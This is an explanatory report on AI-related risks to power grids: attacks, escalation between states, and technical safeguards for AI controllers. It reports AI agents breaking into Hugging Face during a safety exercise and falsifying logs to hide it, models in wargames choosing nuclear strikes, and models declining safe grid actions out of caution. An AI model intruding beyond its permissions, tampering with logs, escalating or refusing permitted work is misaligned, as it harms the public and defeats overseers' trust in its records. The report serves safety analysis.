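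Ji and colleagues found that routine monitoring would detect their attack poorly, because it averages power readings over too long a period. Dedicated electrical sensors did much better. Batteries, fast-acting capacitors and filters near the servers can absorb the variation before it reaches the grid. Data-centre owners have a reason to install such equipment even if no one attacks, since normal AI training also makes power demand jump.

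### What attackers have done so far

The best-documented recent attack on energy sites took place in Poland on 29 December 2025, when attackers struck about 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat and power. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported that the farms lost contact with the grid operator but continued to generate, and that heat supplies were not interrupted. The farms' local controls could evidently run without outside instructions, which limited what the attackers achieved. AI seems to have played a small part. CERT Polska suspected that a language model had helped write a destructive program used against a manufacturing company in the same campaign, but its account describes no automated escalation.

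On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned about attackers who use AI tools for several stages of an intrusion, with little human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that they have done so since at least October and that their targets include critical infrastructure. Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı* reports on an FBI notice about one such tool, Artex, which can cut the time from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to less than three hours. The notice lists energy among the sectors where attackers have used Artex. Neither report mentions a power cut or a chain of automatic reactions.

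Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a compatible conclusion in November, when it described AI-assisted attacks as faster but not new. Its finding also concerns AI as a tool for attackers, not automatic equipment that makes an attack worse. Faster attacks give a utility less time to notice an intruder before the intruder reaches the machinery. But access to an office network doesn't by itself give an attacker the knowledge or connections to black out a region.

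Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, compared past blackouts and found that those caused by cyberattack had been less severe and easier to repair than people feared. After the 2015 attack in Ukraine, for instance, crews restored power by hand within about six hours. Johansmeyer considers a cyberattack that cuts off tens of millions of people highly improbable. But the record of such attacks is short, and few of them hit grids where software controlled as much demand as it does now.

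### How much damage should trigger safeguards?

AI developers need a way to decide when a model is dangerous enough to justify costly safeguards. One possible test is whether the model could help someone cause a certain amount of damage. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which Matthew van der Merwe wrote in July 2026 for the AI governance research centre GovAI, examines a threshold of $100 billion.

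Van der Merwe estimates that an attack on this scale would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused. A comparison with Ukraine gives a similar figure. If all 225,000 customers there had lost power for the full six hours, the total would have been 1.35 million customer-hours. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much.

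The report considers two ways to cause such a blackout: physically damaging critical equipment, or starting a cascade and then keeping the power off. It finds no single technical obstacle that an AI model could remove to make either easy. The main difficulty is organising people with different skills to attack dozens or hundreds of targets. This makes the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger, because a test of one narrow skill would reveal little about whether a model had made the attack feasible.

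The threshold also works badly for the attackers it is meant to cover. A model that let less skilled groups carry out an attack this large would probably create more serious dangers in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack without AI, and the prospect of retaliation strongly discourages them from doing so outside a war. It is therefore unclear how help from AI would affect the risk they pose.

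GovAI suggests that $10 billion may be a more useful threshold, because attacks of that size appear qualitatively easier. If damage rises in proportion to the number of people and days, $10 billion corresponds to 70 million person-days without power, or about a day and a half for 50 million people, roughly the number who lost power in the 2003 blackout. Cyberattacks have already caused losses of this size elsewhere. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that NotPetya, a destructive program that spread worldwide in 2017, cost about $10 billion.

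Automated escalation also matters more at the lower threshold. A cascade can turn a few faults into a regional blackout within minutes, which would save an attacker much of the work of reaching separate targets. It would help much less with keeping the power off for a week while thousands of engineers worked to restore it.

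## Could automated responses turn an outage into a conflict between states?

An outage could help start a conflict between states if automated systems mistook it for an attack and responded across a border. Security software already raises alarms and blocks foreign traffic without human approval. But no government has acknowledged having a system that automatically strikes back at foreign networks, and leaders still decide whether to retaliate. The more plausible danger is that they act quickly on a wrong account of what happened.

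### From a power cut to retaliation

| Step | Does it exist today? | Who decides now |
|---|---|---|
| An outage occurs | Yes, usually with an innocent cause | Nobody |
| Security software labels it an attack | In part: software flags unusual activity | Analysts judge the cause |
| Software blocks foreign traffic | Yes, routinely | Software, within limits that people set |
| Software strikes back at a foreign system | One unconfirmed report of a plan | Officials and commanders |
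| The other state's software responds | Blocking, yes; striking back, unconfirmed | As in the two rows above |
| Leaders act on what their systems report | Possible, but no known case after an outage | Leaders |

Blocking is easy to reverse, and the other government usually won't notice it. Blocking matters more when it cuts off a foreign supplier's remote access to equipment, but the equipment may still keep working, as the Polish wind and solar farms did after the December 2025 attack.

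The best-known account of automatic retaliation comes from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. He told Wired in 2014 that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind, which would recognise an incoming attack, block it and possibly counterattack with no human involved. Snowden objected that attackers route their traffic through other countries, so the program might hit a hospital in a country that had nothing to do with the attack. The agency did not confirm his account. Governments that have openly claimed a power to strike back have kept people in charge. Japan's law of May 2025, for example, lets the police and the military disable servers used in serious cyberattacks, but an independent commission normally has to approve each operation first.

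Automatic retaliation against a power grid would also require access to its operators' networks. The intruders who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 had spent months inside the power companies' networks. Software could use access that people had prepared earlier, but each route works only against particular equipment, and defenders tend to close it once they have seen it. An exchange of such strikes would therefore use up the prepared routes fairly soon.

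Automatic reactions on shared grids already cross borders within seconds, as they did between Spain, Portugal and France in April 2025. But countries on a shared grid also share data and emergency procedures, and most are on good terms. In February 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the grid they had shared with Russia, partly because relations with it were poor. The United States and China share no grid, so a chain of automatic reactions between them would have to run through computer networks.

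The number of steps between an outage and a conflict is reassuring mainly in peacetime. Suppose, for illustration, that four things must go wrong after an outage and that each has a 10% chance. All four would then happen after one in 10,000 outages. A military crisis would make every step more likely, because analysts would expect an attack, commanders might have given their systems more freedom to act, and leaders would be short of time. If each chance rose to 50%, all four would happen after one in 16 outages.

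### Innocent faults that look like attacks

Even without AI, people have mistaken an equipment failure for a foreign attack. In November 2011, a pump failed at a small water utility near Springfield, Illinois. The utility's logs showed a login from a Russian address five months earlier, and a state intelligence centre reported a foreign intrusion. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security found no evidence of one. The login belonged to a contractor who had helped the utility remotely while on holiday in Russia, and nobody had called him before the centre issued its report.

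Military false alarms have sometimes been easier to resolve than an outage would be. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, North America's air defence command, displayed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Staff checked the radars and satellites directly and found no missiles. A similar check could not resolve an outage, because the power really has failed and only the cause is in doubt.

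Finding the cause can take much longer than leaders would be willing to wait. The program that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues that pointed to North Korea. US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack in October 2020, more than two and a half years later.

AI agents have created a new kind of ambiguous case, a real intrusion that no government ordered. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that researchers also detected agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information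 from a map app. Tencent said the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting.

Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if agents like these entered American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no attack was under way, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The agents' logs would be the obvious evidence, but in the Hugging Face case the agents had tampered with theirs.

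### The "flash war" argument and the Flash Crash

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, made the best-known argument that machines could start or widen a war. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he argues that militaries want autonomous weapons because faster reactions win battles, but that accidents between these weapons could make a conflict escalate out of control. He calls this a "flash war", the military equivalent of a stock market "flash crash", in which trading programs make prices collapse within minutes. Regulators responded to past crashes with circuit breakers that halt trading, but battlefields have no equivalent. Scharre raised the idea again in an interview with 80,000 Hours in December 2025.

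*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that many drones and other weapons can already run in fully automated engagement modes.

Scharre's comparison rests on events like the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The staffs of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Share prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis, and buyers were scarce. The main events took place in the market for E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index.

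| Eastern time, p.m. | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought many of the contracts, start selling too; the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders buy and sell over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other; the price falls another 1.7% |
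| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and soon begins to recover |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their earlier prices |

The selling program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Much of that volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts around, so it didn't mean there were plenty of buyers, as high volume normally does. These traders traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up with only about 200 more. Under the 9% rule, the program had to sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to that burst alone. The whole sale took 20 minutes, whereas a similar sale by the same company had once taken more than five hours.

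The selling program did not cause the crash alone. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, noted that the sale was only 1.3% of the day's volume. The program was the largest seller, and it had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the remaining 40,000 over the next six minutes, while prices were rising, so the recovery must have come from the buyers who returned after the pause.

Pauses also did harm that afternoon. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares used programs that stopped trading automatically when prices moved too far. Each firm's pause was prudent, but together the pauses left some shares with almost no buyers, and trades went through at prices as low as a penny and as high as $100,000. The exchange's pause worked better because it stopped everyone in the market at once.

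The comparison with war holds in several ways. The E-Mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes, too fast for most people to work out why. The collapse came from programs reacting to each other, and CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Some traders withdrew because they feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, and the regulators' staffs needed almost five months to publish an explanation. A government facing an unexplained blackout could be just as uncertain, with much more at stake.

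In the 2010 flash crash, the exchange could stop all E-Mini trading, and that evening the exchanges and their regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades. No authority can stop two hostile states in the same way, or undo the destruction of a transformer. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania argues that unless something can halt every side's systems, keeping a human in the loop may only delay escalation, and in some cases could make it worse. This is a good reason not to rely on human approval to stop escalation. A pause by one side could protect that side without stopping the wider conflict, just as share-trading firms protected themselves but not the market when they paused trading.

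These differences would make a flash war worse than a flash crash, but a flash war is also less likely to start. The trading programs had full authority to trade, whereas no state is publicly known to have authorised software to attack another country's infrastructure. Automated weapons at sea or in the air support Scharre's argument better than automated cyber defence does, because they are already authorised to fire in some modes.

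Escalation could also happen with people approving every step. NDU Press (2018) published a fictional history in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange less than two hours after a crisis begins, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. Fiction isn't evidence, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. But the story does identify a weak point, the advice leaders receive when they have little time.

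### Language models in the role of national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested what language models do in a crisis by putting AI agents in charge of eight invented countries. The same model played all eight in each game. On each of 14 simulated days, the agents chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model then described the consequences. Games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and the researchers ran each version ten times per model.

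They scored every action by severity. Reducing tension earned −2, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear use 60. All five models, which date from 2023 or earlier, escalated to some degree, sometimes with sudden jumps that were hard to predict. These are the results for the four with safety training:

| Model | Average score, no opening incident | Average score, opening cyberattack | Violent or nuclear share of actions after the cyberattack |
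|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 17.8 | 1.1% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.1% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 5.8 | 4.8% |

An opening cyberattack raised the score for two models and lowered it for the other two, but most of these changes were within the margin of error. The games are therefore weak evidence that a cyberattack makes models more aggressive. The average score can also mislead, because many small provocations add up to more than a few attacks. After a cyberattack, GPT-4 scored about twice as high as Llama-2-Chat but never used violence.

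A version of GPT-4 without safety training behaved far worse, and about 7% of its actions were nuclear. Its stated reason for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues included this version partly because users can sometimes undo a model's safety training.

Later studies used better models. In March 2025 a team at CSIS published a benchmark of 400 foreign-policy scenarios and found that models differed widely in how readily they recommended escalation. The models also tended to recommend more restraint to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained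 in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, which is a bad sign for decisions made under time pressure. Newer models have since surpassed all three, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

The main objection to these games is that they don't resemble real decisions. A national leader has advisers, allies, a public and something to lose, while a model in a game has a short description of its country and a list of moves. If the list includes nuclear attack and the instructions set countries against each other, we should expect some nuclear attacks. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and warn that the wording of the prompts probably affected the results.

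A comparison with human experts partly addresses this objection. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models, and found that the models could be more aggressive, though the experts also knew it was a game.

The games also leave out the most important step after an outage, which is judging whether an attack took place. In the cyberattack version by Rivera and colleagues, one country has definitely attacked another. A more useful experiment would invent a military crisis and give a model the logs of a real accidental outage, such as the one in Virginia in July 2026. Researchers could measure how often the model attributed the outage to a foreign state, and how often human analysts accepted its answer.

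### Have states shown restraint?

States have often chosen not to escalate after cyberattacks. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found that only 20 had used cyberattacks against each other, mostly at a low level. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes and the United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

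Public opinion may also favour restraint. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to support retaliating with force after a cyberattack than after other attacks, even when they judged the damage to be similar. GovAI notes that the prospect of retaliation gives the most capable states another reason to be cautious when they are not at war.

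This record is good evidence that an outage need not lead to conflict, even when an attack caused it. But in these cases people decided how to respond, and they usually had days or weeks to do so. The evidence would not apply to software with authority to strike back, and it may apply only partly to leaders who receive automated warnings that they have only minutes to decide. No cyberattack has yet cut off power to tens of millions of people, so nobody knows how restrained states would be after one.

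### What governments have agreed

The broadest agreement on attacks against infrastructure is a United Nations norm from 2015. Experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. The General Assembly called on all states to follow the experts' report that December. The norm is voluntary, and it covers only intentional damage, so it does not address an AI agent that breaks into a power company by accident. The same report contains a less famous norm that is more useful here, which is that states should consider the wider context and the difficulty of attribution before they respond to an incident.

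The first formal talks on AI between American and Chinese officials, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. In November 2024, however, the two sides agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

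In September 2026 the United States and China put a further promise in writing. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI, short for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI), and China's State Council published nearly the same sentence with "AI" in place of "SI", as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. The two governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the Chinese statement, they will also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

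The published sentence doesn't define an incident or specify who will answer a call. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each country would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. An agent's unauthorised access to computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said both leaders should learn quickly of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

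Such a channel could help most at the last step of the chain, when leaders are deciding what to believe. If software in one country seemed to be causing an outage in the other, officials could ask whether the activity was intentional and request that it stop. They would still have to decide whether to trust the answer. A telephone call would also come too late to prevent automatic responses in the first seconds, and unlike the pause at the futures exchange, it would not require either side to wait.

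The November 2026 summit in Shenzhen produced a stronger but less formal statement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA found no agreement on military decisions in any written statement released after the talks.

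Even Bessent's version leaves a large gap, because it covers only "major" military actions. A commander might not count disabling a foreign server as major, and when an electricity company's software blocks foreign traffic, that isn't a military action.

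## Which technical safeguards limit an AI controller, and how well do they work?

Technical safeguards can stop a single AI controller from breaking a known limit, as long as the limit and the measurements behind it are correct. They work less well when several controllers share a power line, because checking each controller separately does not limit their combined effect. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, although operators have used some of these safeguards with AI-controlled cooling in real buildings for years.

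| Safeguard | Failure it stops |
|---|---|
| Limits on size and speed of action | One bad command moves a lot of power before anyone can react |
| Safety filter | A command that looks reasonable would overload a line or push voltage out of range |
| Independent protection system | The AI and its filter are both wrong, and equipment is in danger |
| Simpler controller that takes over (the Simplex design) | The AI is heading for a state from which no controller could recover |
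| Randomised delays | Many devices act in the same second |
| Automatic halts | A controller keeps repeating a harmful action |
| Staged release | A new fault reaches every site at once |
| Testing on a simulated copy of the grid | A command has consequences that nobody foresaw |

### Limits and the safety filter

The simplest safeguard limits the size and speed of the changes a controller can make. In RAND's game, the collapses stopped once AI operators could make only small changes. But a fixed limit suits only some conditions. In the neighbourhood battery simulation, no single scaling factor worked with both three and six batteries.

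A safety filter adjusts the limit to the state of the grid. It lets a permitted command through unchanged and replaces any other with the nearest permitted one. For a fleet of batteries, it could solve this problem once a minute:

choose u to minimise (u − a)², subject to

- lowest setting ≤ u ≤ highest setting
- |u − p| ≤ r
- s × (u − p) ≤ m

Here a is the power the AI requests for the fleet, p is the power the fleet draws now, u is the power the filter allows, and r is the largest change allowed per step. The last condition protects a nearby line, which carries a share s of any change and has m megawatts of spare capacity.

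Suppose the AI requests 400 MW for an idle fleet, which is within the equipment's limits. The ramp limit is 50 MW a minute. The line has 120 MW to spare and carries 40% of any change in the fleet's draw, so it has room for an increase of 300 MW (120 ÷ 0.4). The ramp limit is tighter, so the filter allows 50 MW in the first minute. If nothing else changes, the fleet reaches 300 MW after six minutes, and the filter then blocks any further increase.

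The filter works without information about how the AI reached its decision. This helps in practice because, as *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) points out, grid companies may be unable to verify every new controller and manufacturers may refuse to share the details.

### Eight fleets on one line

The same filter fails when eight such fleets act in the same minute. Each fleet's filter detects 120 MW of spare capacity on the line and allows a 50 MW increase in demand, which by itself would add only 20 MW to the line. Together the fleets draw 400 MW more, which adds 160 MW to the line and overloads it by 40 MW.

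A minute later, each filter detects the overload and calculates that its own fleet should cut 100 MW (40 ÷ 0.4), but the ramp limit allows a cut of only 50 MW. If all eight fleets cut by 50 MW, every filter again measures 120 MW of spare capacity on the line, and the cycle repeats.

A shared allowance fixes this. The fleets can safely add 300 MW in total, so each receives 37.5 MW and the line takes exactly 120 MW. Someone has to measure the line, know how many fleets affect it and send each fleet one number a minute. An equal split is simple but can waste capacity. If only three fleets want power, they get 112.5 MW between them, although they could safely draw 150 MW. To avoid that waste, each fleet must report what it wants before the allowances are sent. The fleets' owners, who may be competitors, must also accept whoever divides the capacity.

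Each allowance has to expire after a minute. If a fleet lost its connection and kept reusing its last allowance, it would increase its demand by 37.5 MW every minute, adding 15 MW per minute to a line that was already full. The safe default is for the fleet not to increase its demand again until a new message arrives.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes a general form of this arrangement. Each controller has a contract that states what it guarantees and what it assumes about the others, and together the contracts keep the whole system within its limits.

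Controllers need less communication when each can measure the quantity they are controlling. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, designed filters to keep grid frequency within limits after a sudden shortage or surplus of power. Their ideal filter needs a central computer and a model of the grid. The practical version runs separately at each inverter (the electronics that connect a battery or solar plant to the grid) and uses only local estimates of frequency and how fast it is changing. Because this version only approximates the ideal filter, they also calculated how far frequency might stray past the limits. They tested the design in a detailed simulation of a 39-node grid. The approach does not work for line capacity, because a battery cannot measure a distant line's spare capacity at its own terminals.

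### How well do filters work in tests?

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a learning controller on a simulated 14-node grid after a line outage. The controller lasted an average of 50 out of a possible 200 steps without a filter, and 158 with a filter that simulated each action one step ahead. The filter rejected about 24 actions per run, but the most heavily loaded line still reached 114% of its rating.

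One reason may be that the filter could block a harmful action but did little to relieve an overload the outage had already caused. Malik's formula replaces a rejected action with the nearest safe one, but according to the paper's appendix, the filter replaced it with no action.

A two-level controller that chose from a short list of safe actions did much better with the same kind of filter. It lasted all 200 steps, with a peak loading of 85%, and the filter intervened only once every four runs. The short list therefore probably helped more than the filter, which agrees with RAND's result. On a larger grid, the controller without a filter also lasted all 200 steps. Adding a filter led to about 19 rejections per run and slightly higher peak loading. The paper still contains a note about inserting its charts, which is a reason for some caution about its numbers.

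In data centres, correcting an AI's commands after it chooses them seems to work better than relying on training alone. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a cooling controller that learned by imitation and then had its unsafe commands corrected. This controller broke temperature limits far less often than one that learned from penalties, and it still saved substantial power.

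### Testing commands on a simulated copy

The filter in the worked example predicts a command's effect with one multiplication. A fuller check runs the command on a simulated copy of the grid, often called a digital twin, before releasing it. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested this on a standard 14-node grid. In 500 trials, a random program standing in for a misled language model proposed 421 unsafe commands. A format check would have released them all, while the simulation check released none and blocked no safe commands.

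That perfect score mainly shows that the software applied its rules correctly, because the same model also decided which commands counted as unsafe. Rafy therefore repeated the test with errors in the model. When the actual load at each node could differ from the measurement by up to 20%, the check released 5.6% of unsafe commands. When lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed, it released 30%. Even a 5% error in these line ratings let 10% through. Overstated ratings have a larger effect because they all make the grid look safer than it is, while errors in load partly cancel out across the grid.

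Ordinary record-keeping mistakes can defeat the check too. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated a 123-node local network whose solar plants asked to export more power. Such networks receive electricity on three circuits, called phases. When the records listed one plant on the wrong phase, the simulated copy approved 42% of unsafe requests. An AI using the same records would have agreed with the check, so their agreement would not have shown that a request was safe. Deliberately falsified data can mislead both in the same way.

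Xia's remedy first reads a few smart meters near the plants and adds the predicted voltage rise to the measured voltage. If the result is within limits, it applies a quarter or half of the requested change and compares the network's response with the prediction. When phase records were wrong, these two steps reduced unsafe approvals from 42% to 12%.

When the improved check was optional, Claude Haiku 5.5 called it in 93% of trials and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining violations came from requests the check had wrongly approved. A compulsory check is still sensible for a controller that might skip it, but a more accurate check would have helped more with these models.

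### Protection that the AI cannot change

A protection system is even more independent, because it acts on its own sensor and a fixed setting. It can therefore catch a dangerous command even when the AI, the filter and the simulated copy all have the same false information.

This works only if the AI cannot alter the settings, so owners need to keep them outside its permissions, preferably on equipment that no one can change remotely. Amazon's incident with the coding agent Kiro showed how an agent can end up with broader permissions than anyone intended.

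Some developers now also want AI to help write the rules. *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid* (Knuckey, 2026) describes a demonstration of a simulated substation that was still under development. An operator told the system to open a disconnector, a type of switch, and it refused because a circuit breaker had to open first. The software had taken this rule from the utility's written procedure, without an engineer coding it. Extracting rules automatically saves work, but if the software misreads the procedure, the mistake becomes part of the safeguard. The developers' method includes review by specialists, which is important for any rule meant to restrain an AI.

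### A simpler controller that takes over

In the Simplex design, an advanced controller runs the equipment while a decision module monitors it. The module hands control to a simpler, verified controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. The simpler controller doesn't need to perform as well as the advanced one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, an aircraft safety system whose fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

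In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested the design on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with its own generation. A neural network controlled the voltage from solar panels, with a conventional droop controller as the fallback. To test the switch, they replaced the network with a faulty controller that kept raising the voltage. The decision module switched to the fallback about nine milliseconds before the voltage would have passed its limit. It never switched in 100 ordinary runs with the neural network. The fallback controlled the voltage more slowly, taking 102 milliseconds to settle it instead of 68.

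Such a late switch works only because the droop controller acts within milliseconds. In an AI data centre that no longer keeps a buffer of cold coolant, the conventional cooling controller takes minutes to react, so the decision module would have to switch to it minutes in advance. This may be impossible when the servers' power demand jumps within seconds. A better fallback would be to reduce the processors' power immediately and let the cooling catch up.

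Handing control back to the AI controller has received less attention. In the traditional design, the simpler controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, *Neural Simplex Architecture*, 2019). Damare and colleagues let the neural network return only when the system was likely to stay safe for several steps. Without such a rule, the two controllers could keep swapping, and the switching itself could disturb the system.

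A similar fallback has worked in real buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports live trials by DeepMind, Google and the building company Trane at two sites, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the AI allowed pessimistically for errors in its predictions, and the existing controller took over when no safe action remained. Each trial lasted about three months, between the hottest and coldest seasons. The results are good evidence that an AI controller can save energy with these precautions in place, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in a heatwave, when fewer actions are safe.

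### Randomised delays and automatic halts

Devices that follow the same price tend to act at the same time. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) cites a simulation of Swedish local networks by Lundblad and colleagues. When every car was electric and charged according to the hourly price, the average peak was 73% higher than with no electric cars, versus 51% higher with ordinary charging patterns.

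A random delay staggers when devices start. If the 200 home batteries that shared a transformer each waited a random time of up to 15 minutes, their demand would grow by about 67 kW a minute instead of jumping by 1,000 kW. But the load would still pass the transformer's limit after about nine minutes, because the batteries that had already started would still be charging. Reducing the total load requires a different measure, such as a charge based on each customer's monthly peak, which kept the increase to 10% in the Swedish simulation.

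Delays work better for short tasks. In the invented example of 5,000 machines that all needed to renew leases, the software could handle 100 renewals a minute. If the machines had spread their attempts over an hour, about 83 would have arrived each minute and the queue would have stayed short. Delays are harmful when equipment must respond quickly, as with batteries that have two seconds to support a falling grid frequency.

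An automatic halt stops a controller that has made too many changes or keeps making a problem worse. The five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash worked partly because trading can stop completely. A power grid has to keep running, so designers must specify what the equipment does after its controller halts. For example, a battery might be supplying 100 MW at the evening peak when its control software halts. Cutting the output to zero would create a sudden shortage, but holding it at 100 MW would eventually drain the battery. A sensible rule might be to hold the output for a few minutes while an operator arranges a replacement.

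Another safeguard is to undo the controller's recent changes. *Grid-Agent* (2025), a system of language-model agents that repairs overloads and voltage problems on standard test networks, tests its actions in isolation and can reverse them automatically. On a real grid, if an agent opens a line by mistake and a power plant trips as a result, reconnecting the line won't bring the plant back online.

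### Staged release

*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for AI control of liquid cooling, sets out a plan for moving a controller from simulation to a working data centre. Developers train the controller in simulation with built-in limits, then test it with real control hardware. Next, it runs in "shadow mode", where it receives live data from a data centre but its decisions are logged, not carried out. Finally, operators give it control in phases.

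Shadow mode reveals many bad decisions without risk to the equipment, but it can't show how other controllers would respond, because the AI's commands never reach the plant. The phased part of a release can show this if operators measure more than whether anything has gone wrong. In the invented market of battery fleets, 80 fleets caused no lasting trouble but 120 made prices unstable. An operator who added fleets gradually could measure how much of each price disturbance remained after one step. The share would be 20% with 20 fleets and 40% with 40. If that trend continued, it would reach 100% at 100 fleets, and disturbances would no longer shrink. The operator would have this warning well before the first failure, provided that the fleets' software didn't change in the meantime.

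Updates to an AI controller need to go through the same stages as the original release. Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 showed how quickly a bad file can spread when software sends every new version to the whole network.

### What do the safeguards cost?

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) measured how much efficiency is lost to safeguards on a simulated rural network. Three AI agents forecast demand and renewable output, estimated voltages and decided how to use batteries and renewable plants. The researchers inserted errors into the agents' messages over 16 test days. In the worst case, an error in units or scale raised the voltage at seven nodes beyond the limit of 5% above normal, with a peak of 6.7% above normal.

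| Protection | Readings outside voltage limits | Renewable energy wasted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | 30.1 MWh |
| Plain safety filter | 0 | 50.0 MWh |
| Verifier that checks messages and repairs unsafe commands | 0 | 32.7 MWh |
| Expert controller that knows the true state of the grid | 0 | 30.0 MWh |

The plain filter was safe but wasted two-thirds more energy than the expert. The verifier came much closer to the expert's level of waste by intervening only where it found a problem. Simpler error detectors combined with the same repair method did nearly as well, so the repairs may matter more than the verifier's design. Violations returned when the repairs had no safety margin, and the margin had to be much larger when the data were old. In one set of runs that replaced suspect voltage estimates with earlier ones, the repairs wasted 1,434 MWh, compared with 158 MWh for the expert.

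Safety margins also cause false stops. In Xia's tests, a margin of 0.5% of normal voltage rejected 51% of safe requests, and a margin of 1% rejected all of them. Xia chose requests close to the limit, so the rates on an ordinary day would be much lower. However, solar plants push local voltage towards its limit on sunny days, when they have the most power to sell. The check with meter readings and a trial step rejected 22% of safe requests, a better trade-off than either margin.

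A cautious AI controller can waste capacity even when no filter restricts it. When the Claude models in the same study made their own decisions, they released only 68% to 76% of the extra solar output that was safe. A simple program whose decisions went through Xia's check released 96%.

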